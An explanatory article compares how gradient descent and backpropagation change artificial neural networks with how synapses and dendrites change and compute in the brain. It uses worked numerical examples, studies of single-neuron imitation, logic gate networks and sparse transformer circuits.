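# What gradient-based training changes inside neural networks, compared with learning in the brain

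## How a network's weights are trained, and how synapses change

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through a large set of simple, connected units. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to the ones its builders want. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and so are the programs that label photographs. The brain also has connections, the synapses between nerve cells, and their strength can change with experience. Most introductions therefore describe a neural network as learning the way a brain does, by adjusting the strengths of its connections on a large amount of data. We will call this explanation the weight account.

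### The weight account

Some prominent scientists and institutions have compared a network's weights to synapses. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular page on the physics award to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, describes nodes as representing neurons, and connections that can become stronger or weaker as representing synapses. Scientific American explained the prize in much the same terms. Terrence Sejnowski, who developed an early generative network with Hinton in the 1980s, goes further. In *The Power of Learning*, Sejnowski and Raphael (2026) tell young readers that AI systems learn by mimicking the brain, and that whatever a person learns always changes the connections between brain cells. In their machine example, a network learns to recognize the handwritten digit 2. People label thousands of images, the network answers yes or no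 to each, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights after a wrong answer. In a discussion of AI in classrooms reported by the University of Toronto, Hinton said that a child who learns something is "changing these billions of connection strengths".

Textbooks tend to be more cautious about the brain. OpenStax's *Synaptic Mechanisms of Long-Term Memory* presents it as a hypothesis that long-term storage relies on changes in synaptic strength, and says that decades of research, most of it on animals, have supported this.

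The weight account combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. A large dataset, for example, may well be necessary for what people now want networks to do, but it is not part of the mechanism by which a weight changes. The training procedure most used today already worked in 1986 on a set of 64 examples. Early networks could also be small. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, compared with more than a trillion adjustable numbers in some language models, according to the Nobel page.

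The claimed likeness to the brain is less well supported. The Nobel page presents psychologist Donald Hebb's hypothesis, that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons work together, as still one of the basic rules for updating artificial networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), written for the same award, gives Hebb's rule the narrower role of setting the weights of a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recalls them from fragments. Networks with several layers get their weights from backpropagation, which also adjusts connection strengths but does so very differently.

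### Units, layers and representations

In 1943, the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model neuron that turns a weighted sum of incoming signals into an outgoing one. Modern artificial units follow the same plan. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, its output for that input. A positive weight lets one unit raise another's total, and a negative weight lets it lower that total.

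Most units also have a bias, a constant added to the total whatever the input. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats the bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so training can adjust it like any other weight. The bias works as a threshold with the sign reversed. The function applied to the total is normally non-linear. It has to be for extra layers to help, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

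A layer is a group of units that take their input from the group below and send their output to the group above. Networks usually have hidden layers between the input and output layers, and the task does not specify what the activations in these hidden layers should be. The pattern of activations that an input produces in a layer is the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the representation.

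Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network on facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. One such fact was who Colin's aunts are. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English or as a member of the youngest generation. The 24 input units fed into a group of six hidden units. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 possible facts, one of the six mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded the generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network then answered the four remaining facts correctly. Four facts are a small test, but training had clearly produced features in the hidden units that the researchers had not specified.

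Activations and weights change on different timescales. This separation is central to the framework in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026), in which a network's state evolves quickly while its parameters (the weights and biases) stay fixed, and learning adapts the parameters slowly. Likewise, in the brain, firing changes from moment to moment, while synaptic strength mostly changes more slowly.

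### One training step in numbers

Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the targets; a common choice is half the squared difference. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its entry:

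new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step.

The smallest network that shows the important parts of training is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with two weights, no biases and no non-linear function. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 0.4 and the target is 1.

In the forward pass, the hidden activation is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The output is 0.8 below the target, so the loss is half the square of 0.8, or 0.32.

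The backward calculation starts at the output. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so a higher output would reduce the loss. The second weight affects the output in proportion to the hidden activation, so its gradient is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.40. The first weight affects the output only through the hidden unit and the second weight. The loss changes with the hidden activation at a rate of −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32, and since the input is 1, the first weight's gradient is also −0.32.

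With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.532 and the second to 0.44. The output becomes about 0.234 and the loss about 0.293. The loss falls by 0.0267, slightly more than the 0.0262 calculated from the gradient alone. The two figures differ because the gradient is exact only for an infinitely small step, which is why practitioners take many short steps instead of one long one.

In this procedure, the right change for a connection depends on what lies downstream of it. The first weight's gradient, for example, is calculated using the second weight, 0.4. If the second weight had been −0.4, with the same input, hidden activation and target, the output would have been −0.2, the rate at the output −1.2, and the first weight's gradient −1.2 × −0.4 = +0.48. Gradient descent would then have lowered the first weight to 0.452 instead of raising it. If the second weight had been 0, the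 first weight would not have changed.

Backpropagation is this backward calculation for networks of any size. To find the error rate at a hidden unit that feeds many others, the procedure multiplies the error rate at each of those units by the weight on the connection to it, and adds up the products. It also allows for the slope of each unit's non-linear function. It then does the same for the layer below. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every weight in the network. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges that others had applied the scheme to related problems before 1986. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that it could train networks with a hidden layer on tasks that are impossible without one, and the Academy rates this demonstration as the more important part.

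Backpropagation only computes the gradient, and how to use it to update the weights is a separate choice. In the 1986 experiments, the gradient was accumulated over all the examples before any weight changed, and each step also included part of the previous one. Going through every example before each update takes too much computation for a large dataset. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes stochastic gradient descent as estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples and updating the weights immediately. The estimate is noisy, but each step takes far less computation, which makes training very large networks feasible.

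Learning requires credit assignment, which means finding which connections to change, and by how much, to improve performance. This is easy for connections that run straight to the output, because their effect on the error is direct. Only these connections were adjustable in Frank Rosenblatt's three-layer network of 1957, which could not handle problems such as "one or the other but not both". Credit assignment is hard for hidden units because the task does not specify what they should do. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how each weight affects the error. It is unclear whether a brain could do the same calculation, and "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) called the procedure "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

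### How a synapse changes

At a chemical synapse, the most common kind in the human brain, two nerve cells come close together without touching. When a spike (a brief electrical pulse) in the sending, or presynaptic, cell reaches the synapse, the cell releases a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving, or postsynaptic, cell. At most excitatory synapses the chemical is glutamate, which makes the postsynaptic cell more likely to fire. The strength of the synapse is the size of the postsynaptic cell's response to one presynaptic spike. It depends partly on how much glutamate the presynaptic cell releases and how many receptors the postsynaptic cell has at the synapse. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in that strength.

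Hebb offered a rule for such change in 1949, well before anyone had recorded it. In the Academy's paraphrase, simultaneous and repeated activation of two neurons leads to a stronger synapse between them. Theorists often write this as a product:

change in weight = rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

The two-weight chain shows how much Hebb's rule differs from gradient descent. At a rate of 0.1, the first weight gains 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the second gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. The output rises from 0.2 to about 0.226, which reduces the error if the target is 1. If the target is 0, the Hebbian changes are the same but increase the error, because Hebb's product doesn't include the target. The product also leaves out the downstream weight, so with a target of 1 and a second weight of −0.4, the first weight still gains 0.05, whereas gradient descent would reduce it by 0.048.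 Hebb's rule strengthens connections between units that are already active together, which is useful for storing patterns but doesn't help correct mistakes without some further signal.

Bliss and Lømo (1973) reported direct evidence of lasting change in *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*. In anaesthetised rabbits, they stimulated a bundle of fibres running into the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and recorded the response of the cells at the other end. After one or more bursts of repetitive stimulation, the response to a single pulse was larger in 15 of 18 rabbits, for periods from 30 minutes to 10 hours. This effect is called long-term potentiation, and the opposite effect, a lasting weakening, is called long-term depression. The fiftieth-anniversary review *Long-term potentiation* quotes Bliss and Lømo's caution that whether an intact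 animal uses a property revealed only by synchronous, repetitive volleys was "another matter". That caution still applies, because strengthening a synapse in an experiment shows that synapses can change but not that animals learn by changing them.

The chemistry of synaptic change is partly understood. Glutamate acts on two main types of receptor: AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast response, and NMDA receptors, which let calcium into the postsynaptic cell. The calcium can lead to either a stronger synapse (potentiation) or a weaker one (depression). According to an open textbook from the ROTEL project, in depression the cell removes AMPA receptors from its membrane and so responds less to the same amount of glutamate.

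Because neurons communicate in spikes, "active together" needs a more precise definition. Abbott and Song argued in the late 1990s that a Hebbian rule should depend on the relative timing of presynaptic and postsynaptic spikes, and by then experiments had begun to measure the effect of that timing. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, paired spikes in rat neurons grown in a dish. The synapse grew stronger when the postsynaptic cell repeatedly fired within 20 milliseconds after the presynaptic one, and weaker when it fired within 20 milliseconds before. In this process, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, an input that could have helped cause the postsynaptic spike gains strength, and an input that came too late loses it.

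*A Survey of Robotics Control Based on Learning-Inspired Spiking Neural Networks* gives a standard formula. With Δt for the time of the postsynaptic spike minus the time of the presynaptic spike:

change = A₊ × exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is zero or more

change = −A₋ × exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is less than zero

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible strengthening and weakening, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how fast the effect fades as the time between the spikes increases. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a plausible value, a gap of 5 milliseconds gives 78% of the full strengthening and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives about 5%.

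Real synapses vary in how closely they follow this curve. The overview *Timing to be precise?* puts the effective window anywhere from 10 to about 100 milliseconds. It also lists places where the order is reversed, so that a synapse strengthens when the postsynaptic spike comes first, including the striatum, the adult hippocampus and part of the adult mouse cortex. A synapse's starting strength can also matter. In the simulations of *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, where each spike adds a pulse of calcium and the calcium drives the change, strong synapses weaken faster and weak ones strengthen faster. The timing rule is therefore best treated as a family of rules that includes the well-known textbook curve.

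The rules above are all local, meaning that the change at a synapse depends on the two cells that meet there and on the synapse itself. None of them includes a term for whether the animal did well or badly, and none depends on the strength of connections further along. They describe when a synapse changes, but they don't solve credit assignment.

### Four things that training can change

Saying that training changes a network can mean that it changes the network's weights, input-output function, representations or algorithm. Another small network from the 1986 paper illustrates all four. It had six on-or-off inputs, two hidden units and one output, and was trained to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. Eight of the 64 possible patterns are symmetrical. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the full set.

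The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and training made them larger and gave them a regular pattern. For each of the two hidden units, the weights from mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign. The sizes of the three weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4 (about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2).

A network's input-output function maps each possible input to an output. Because its weights were so close to zero, the untrained network must have given nearly the same output for every pattern. The trained network turned its output on for the eight symmetrical patterns and off for the other 56.

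The representations are the activations of the two hidden units. After training, both units stayed off when the pattern was symmetrical, and one of them turned on for any other pattern.

The algorithm is the procedure by which the network gets from input to output. Here it amounts to weighing one half of the pattern against the other. Mirror-image inputs cancel, and because of the 1:2:4 ratio no two different half-patterns produce the same total, so that only an exact mirror image brings the sum to zero. A negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and a positive bias turns the output on. (Sejnowski and Raphael use "algorithm" for the recipe that changes the connections. The usual name for that recipe is a learning rule, and it is a different thing from the algorithm that the trained network carries out.)

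Each of these can change without some of the others. In the two-weight chain, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give the same function as weights of 1 and 0.2, since only the product matters. The hidden activation doubles, but the output stays the same. In Rosenblatt's network, training changed the weights and the function but could not change the representations, because the connections into the middle layer were fixed by hand, as Rumelhart and his co-authors point out. In modern networks, the representations can stay nearly fixed even when training is free to change every connection. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and contrast it with the rich regime, in which the representations change to suit the task.

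Two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms. A network with eight hidden units, one for each symmetrical pattern, could also sort all 64 patterns perfectly, but it would use a lookup table instead of comparing the halves of each pattern. No test on those 64 patterns could distinguish the two networks. Testing on held-out cases can sometimes reveal such a difference. For example, a pure lookup table of the 100 training facts about the two families would have had no entry for the remaining four.

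Training an artificial network changes only its weights and biases, so any other change in the network results from these. But knowing all the new values is not enough to know which features the network has formed or what procedure it now follows. In 2026, Montanari and colleagues still described the relationship between learned features, parameters and the resulting computation as lacking a mechanistic interpretation.

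For an animal, even the claim about weights has to be tested by experiment, because nobody can measure the strengths of all its synapses before and after a lesson. Researchers measure a few synapses, record activity or watch behaviour, and each measurement bears on a different one of the four. A rat that runs a maze faster than it did last week has changed its input-output function, but researchers can't tell from its running time which synapses changed, or whether they changed by Hebb's rule, by spike timing or by something closer to a gradient.

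## How an artificial unit compares with a nerve cell and a logic gate

In the weight account, learning happens in the connections, and the units are simple parts that add up what they receive. An artificial unit is that simple by definition, but a nerve cell may be much more complicated. If it is, a list of synaptic strengths would leave out much of what the brain computes.

### Nerve cells as logic gates

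Today's trainable unit descends from a model neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943 in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Because a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, they treated firing as "true" and silence as "false". Their neuron works in discrete time steps and fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. It was a model of logic and had no learning rule. They assumed that the connections never change, and argued that a fixed net could replace one that learns.

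A logic gate converts on-or-off inputs into an on-or-off output by a fixed rule. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active, which makes it an AND gate. If the threshold is 1, the neuron fires when either input is active, which makes it an OR gate. Since the two gates differ only in the threshold, training that adjusts a unit's bias can turn one into the other.

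A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), the "one or the other but not both" problem that Rosenblatt's network could not solve. Suppose the unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and fires when its total reaches a threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ has to be greater than 0. It must fire for each input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this, so training cannot make the unit compute XOR.

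A network with a second layer can compute XOR. One hidden unit computes OR and another computes AND. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and receives the OR unit's output with a weight of +1 and the AND unit's output with a weight of −1.

| Input A | Input B | OR unit | AND unit | Total at output | XOR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
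| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mathematician John von Neumann thought the comparison with logic gates was only partly right. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, he accepted that the nerve impulse looks digital because it is all-or-nothing. But the chemical processes around it are graded, and nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, so a train of digital pulses can carry an analog quantity. Von Neumann noted that this code is imprecise but tolerates errors. Losing a few pulses changes a firing rate only slightly, whereas one wrong digit can make a number in a computer badly wrong. He also suspected that a neuron's response might depend on where its active synapses are as well as how many there are.

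Later research on dendrites, the branches on which a nerve cell receives most of its input, has borne out that last suspicion. Artificial intelligence still relies almost entirely on the "point neuron", which adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one place, as Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, point out. In pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, a single branch can produce its own electrical event, called a dendritic spike. One kind depends on NMDA receptors, which pass current only when glutamate has bound to them and the voltage around them has already risen. Several neighbouring synapses active together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Hu and colleagues compare this to a nuanced form of AND. (They also discuss models in which signals to the apical dendrite guide learning.)

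Some dendrites may be able to compute XOR. The proof above assumes that a unit which fires at one total also fires at every higher total. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported a response in human cortical dendrites that breaks this assumption, because it is strongest just above threshold and weakens as the input grows. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated three human cells with such dendrites and two groups of synapses. Either group alone made the cell fire, but both together held the dendrite at a high voltage that blocked further spikes. The effect persisted when the synapses were spread over several branches, but broke down when they all fired at the same instant. The simulations used inputs chosen to test for XOR, so they show only that such a cell could compute it under some conditions. It is unknown whether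 any cell in a living brain does so.

### Training a network to imitate one cell

Researchers have also tried to measure how much one nerve cell computes by training an artificial network to copy it. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* traces the idea to Poirazi and Mel, who found in 2003 that a network needed at least two layers to predict a pyramidal cell's output, with a hidden layer for the branches and an output layer for the cell body. Studies from that period predicted only firing rates averaged over time.

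In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to predict the milliseconds in which a cell fires, which is a harder target. They used a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 cell from a rat's cortex, including its branches, ion channels and synapses. They sent random spikes to the synapses, recorded the simulated voltage and spikes, and trained networks by backpropagation to predict both from the same input. Their score for spike prediction, the AUC, is the probability that the network's output is higher for a random millisecond with a spike than for a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

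For comparison, they also imitated an integrate-and-fire cell, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total fade, and fires at a threshold.

| Simulated cell | Network that fitted it well | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire cell | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

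The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to model the full cell. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the authors' own research centre at the Hebrew University, puts the network's size at 600 to 900 point neurons.

Most of the extra depth comes from the NMDA receptors, whose current depends on neighbouring synapses and lasts for tens of milliseconds. In the imitating network, synapses at the far end of the apical dendrite helped to predict when the cell would fire, but their weights were close to zero when the cell lacked these receptors. Even after the receptors were removed, a single unit failed to copy the layer 5 cell, so the receptors cannot be the only source of the cell's complexity.

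Beniaguev and colleagues argue that a cortical cell does not learn like a small deep network. In their model, synaptic plasticity can change only the first layer of the equivalent network, where the synaptic inputs arrive. The deeper layers represent how the cell turns input into output, and their weights stay fixed. On this view, the weight account could still be right that learning in the brain happens in the connections, but each cell would do far more than an artificial unit.

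Six years later, several of the same researchers used a related method to compare species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, kept the imitating network at three layers of 128 units and measured how badly it copied each cell. This is the preprint of a paper that PNAS published in 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. Their functional complexity index is

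FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator always equals 2, so the index is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. A higher index means the cell is harder to copy.

Across 12 human and 12 rat cell models, the index averaged 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells. The two groups did not overlap. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, the authors' data page, the highest rat value is 0.251 and the lowest human value is 0.315. However, the logarithm in the index magnifies small differences in AUC. A rat cell from layer 2/3 with an AUC of 0.9976 scores 0.19, while a human cell from the same layer with an AUC of 0.9928 scores 0.43. The network makes about three times as many ranking errors on the human cell, but it copies both cells very well.

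The human cells were harder to copy partly because of their shape. The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index, while the number of branches between forks accounted for only 29%. The preprint also reports that 23 measurements of shape explain all the variation, but this is uninformative because a linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit any 24 numbers exactly.

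The rest of the difference came from the synapses. The simulated human cells had larger NMDA currents that rose more steeply with voltage, as some experiments have found, although the preprint cites a 2022 study as a counterpoint. When every cell received rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear. Either change to the NMDA current alone raised the index only slightly, but the full set of human synaptic properties raised it significantly, even in rat cells.

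### What the size of the imitator measures

The size of a network that successfully imitates a neuron is an upper limit on the size needed. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller network might do as well if training could find it. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model neuron with internal memory that matched a detailed model of a layer 5 cell using a few thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier type of network had needed millions. "A neuron equals a seven-layer network" is therefore a poor summary of the earlier finding, because the number of layers depends on the type of network as well as on the cell.

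The index in the PNAS study also depends on the chosen network, as Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the ranking of a subset of cells stayed the same whether the network had two or seven layers. A 2025 review from the group, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one human cell with one rat cell and finds the human cell harder to copy at every depth. The ranking of the cells is therefore probably more reliable than their numerical scores.

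*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes another measure of complexity that doesn't rely on imitation. It counts how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at the same time without the spikes affecting one another. This count is a lower limit on the number of separately operating parts, because branches that interact when active together may still work independently at other times.

Imitating a cell reproduces only its input-output function, so a good copy may divide the computation differently from the dendrites. In these studies, the target was a simulated cell driven by random input. The dendrites in the PNAS models had no voltage-sensitive ion channels, so the models could not have produced the XOR response described above. ELSC leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses.

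The PNAS study did not test human or rat abilities, so Hebrew University's press release about it, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026), goes well beyond the data. Testing whether complex cells make a better network requires changing the cells while keeping the wiring the same. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this with artificial networks of leaky-memory neurons, in which the number of memory units per neuron can vary while the number of neurons stays fixed, or the other way round. As its title states, the benefit of matching connections to the layout of the sensory input depends on how complex each neuron is.

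### Trained networks and digital circuits

A brain may resemble a neural network at least as much as a computer chip made of logic gates does. Engineers design a chip to meet a specification and can say what each block is for. The builders of a neural network choose its layout and training procedure, but gradient descent sets the weights. Nobody decided, for example, that one hidden unit in the family-tree network should separate the generations.

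A gate's output is also limited to 0 or 1, while an activation can usually take many values in between. Gradient descent depends on these intermediate values. If a unit has a hard threshold, a tiny change in a weight almost never changes its output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the weight to improve the network. The chip that runs the network stores each activation in bits, but it uses enough of them to represent small changes.

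In an ordinary computer, the processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. In the brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength also passes on the signal. An artificial network resembles the brain in this way only in its mathematical description, where a weight is both a stored value and part of the calculation. The hardware still keeps the weights in memory and sends them to the processor like any other data.

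To some extent, neural networks tolerate damage better than chips because each output depends on many small contributions, but this tolerance depends heavily on which weights are lost. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed half or more of the weights in large language models with little loss of accuracy, although the method selected the weights carefully and adjusted the ones that remained. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) found that removing one particular weight could destroy a model's ability to produce sensible text.

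Chips are also useful because people already know how they work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the games, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three.

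Some transistors mattered to only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because that game happened to need the small general operations they carry out. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, much as some cells in the visual system respond to light. The patterns in the data were real, but they revealed little about how the processor works and did not show how its designers had organized it.

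Methods that fail on the 6502 chip might do better on a brain, which has many similar, partly redundant cells. But the study shows that finding the parts a behaviour needs, or the parts whose activity correlates with it, is not enough to discover the algorithm. The same caution applies to artificial networks, where researchers can record and disable every unit.

### Logic gates produced by training

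Gradient descent can produce a network that consists entirely of logic gates. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, did this by replacing each gate with a smooth formula during training. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the formulas include:

AND = a × b

OR = a + b − a × b

XOR = a + b − 2 × a × b

Logic gates can be written as formulas that also accept values between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Inputs of exactly 0 or 1 give the usual answers. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, and small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the outputs. In a network built from such formulas, each unit begins as a mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, and training adjusts the proportions. After training, only the gate with the largest share in each unit is kept,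 which leaves an ordinary digital circuit. One such network classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

In these networks, the wiring is random and fixed, and the connections have no strengths to adjust, so training changes what each unit does with its inputs. They are a clear exception to the account that training adjusts weights, even though they are still trained by gradient descent. These circuits are also as digital as a processor but have no designer, whereas the comparison with chips tends to treat being digital and being designed as going together.

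Researchers have since applied the method to harder problems. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues used 61 million gates to classify a standard set of small colour photographs with about 86% accuracy. Each gate is simple, but nobody could read a circuit that large from beginning to end. Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, trained a gate network to reproduce the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid turns on or off according to a known rule based on its neighbours.

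### Sparse transformers and the meanings of "circuit"

Another way to make a network easier to understand is to give it fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

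They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal parts that could still do it while every other part was held at its average activation. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The researchers could follow the quotation-mark task step by step. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention mechanism brings information forward from earlier positions in the text. It uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the position where the closing mark belongs, and the model then predicts a matching mark. The path has about a dozen parts. The researchers went further than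 the microprocessor experiment because they explained what each part contributes, as well as showing that it is necessary.

Sparsity made the models easier to read, but they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and could only partly explain how they did some of the more complicated tasks. The quotation-mark result shows that gradient descent can produce a procedure people can read when training severely limits the connections, but it does not show that an ordinary model uses the same procedure.

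Gao and colleagues use "circuit" in the sense common in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of some of its features and the weighted connections between them. Researchers pick out this kind of circuit after training because it seems to account for a particular behaviour. Engineers, by contrast, design and build electronic circuits, while a neural circuit in the brain is a group of connected nerve cells.

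Nobody designs the circuits in a trained neural network, and a circuit's boundaries depend partly on how researchers look for it. They may find a different subgraph if they change the task, require greater accuracy, or switch off the remaining parts in another way. One unit may also belong to several circuits. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour survives. They then restore the rest, disable the circuit, and check whether the behaviour fails. If both happen, the circuit is sufficient and necessary for that behaviour on the examples they tried.

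## Mathematical analysis: which changes gradient descent makes, and in what order

Finding a circuit in a trained network doesn't explain how training produced it, or why training produced that circuit instead of another that would do the same job. Theorists can calculate the whole course of training for very small networks, and for some large ones under simplifying assumptions. Most of the examples below have only two or three weights, so readers can check them by hand.

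### Different weights, same function

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a ReLU has an incoming weight of 3, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 4. An input of 1 gives an activation of 2, so the unit contributes 8 to the next total. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias, to 6 and −2, and halving the outgoing weight, to 2, raises the activation to 4 but leaves the contribution at 8. An input of 0 gives a negative total in both versions, so the unit contributes nothing.

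If a ReLU's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by any positive number, and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number, the network's output stays the same for every input. This is because doubling a ReLU's total input, for example, doubles its output, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs therefore has 1,000 independent ways to change its weights by arbitrarily large amounts without affecting the output, so the distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

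The two versions would then learn differently. For the same error, the rescaled unit's incoming weight has a gradient half as large as before, and its outgoing weight has one twice as large. Rescaling also changes the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, a difference that training in very small steps keeps constant. This difference is 9 + 1 − 16 = −6 in the original unit and 36 + 4 − 4 = 36 in the rescaled one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces such constants to symmetries like this rescaling. Because ordinary training takes finite, noisy steps, it keeps these quantities only approximately constant.

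### Why stronger patterns come first

The two-weight chain from the first section shows how the order of learning arises. Call its first weight a and its second b, so that the hidden value is ax and the output is y = abx. The target is y = sx, and training has succeeded when ab = s. If the steps are very small, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a time of 1.9 means 190 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

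Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight. When both are small, both change slowly, however large the error is. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Growth is slow at first, fastest halfway and slow again near the end. The time that u takes to get from a small starting value u₀ to half of s is

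t = (1/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half its target at time 1.90 for s = 2 and at time 3.45 for s = 1. At time 1.90, the network with s = 1 has reached only about 4% of its target.

A single weight w, by contrast, changes at a rate of s − w, so it moves fastest at the start and takes about the same time to reach half of any target s. The next table gives the time to reach half the target for networks with one, two or three layers of weights, all starting from equal weights with a product of 0.001.

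| Layers of weights | Time to half of s = 2 | Time to half of s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 9.14 |

All three networks can compute exactly the same functions. Depth adds a long plateau at the start and makes the stronger target come first.

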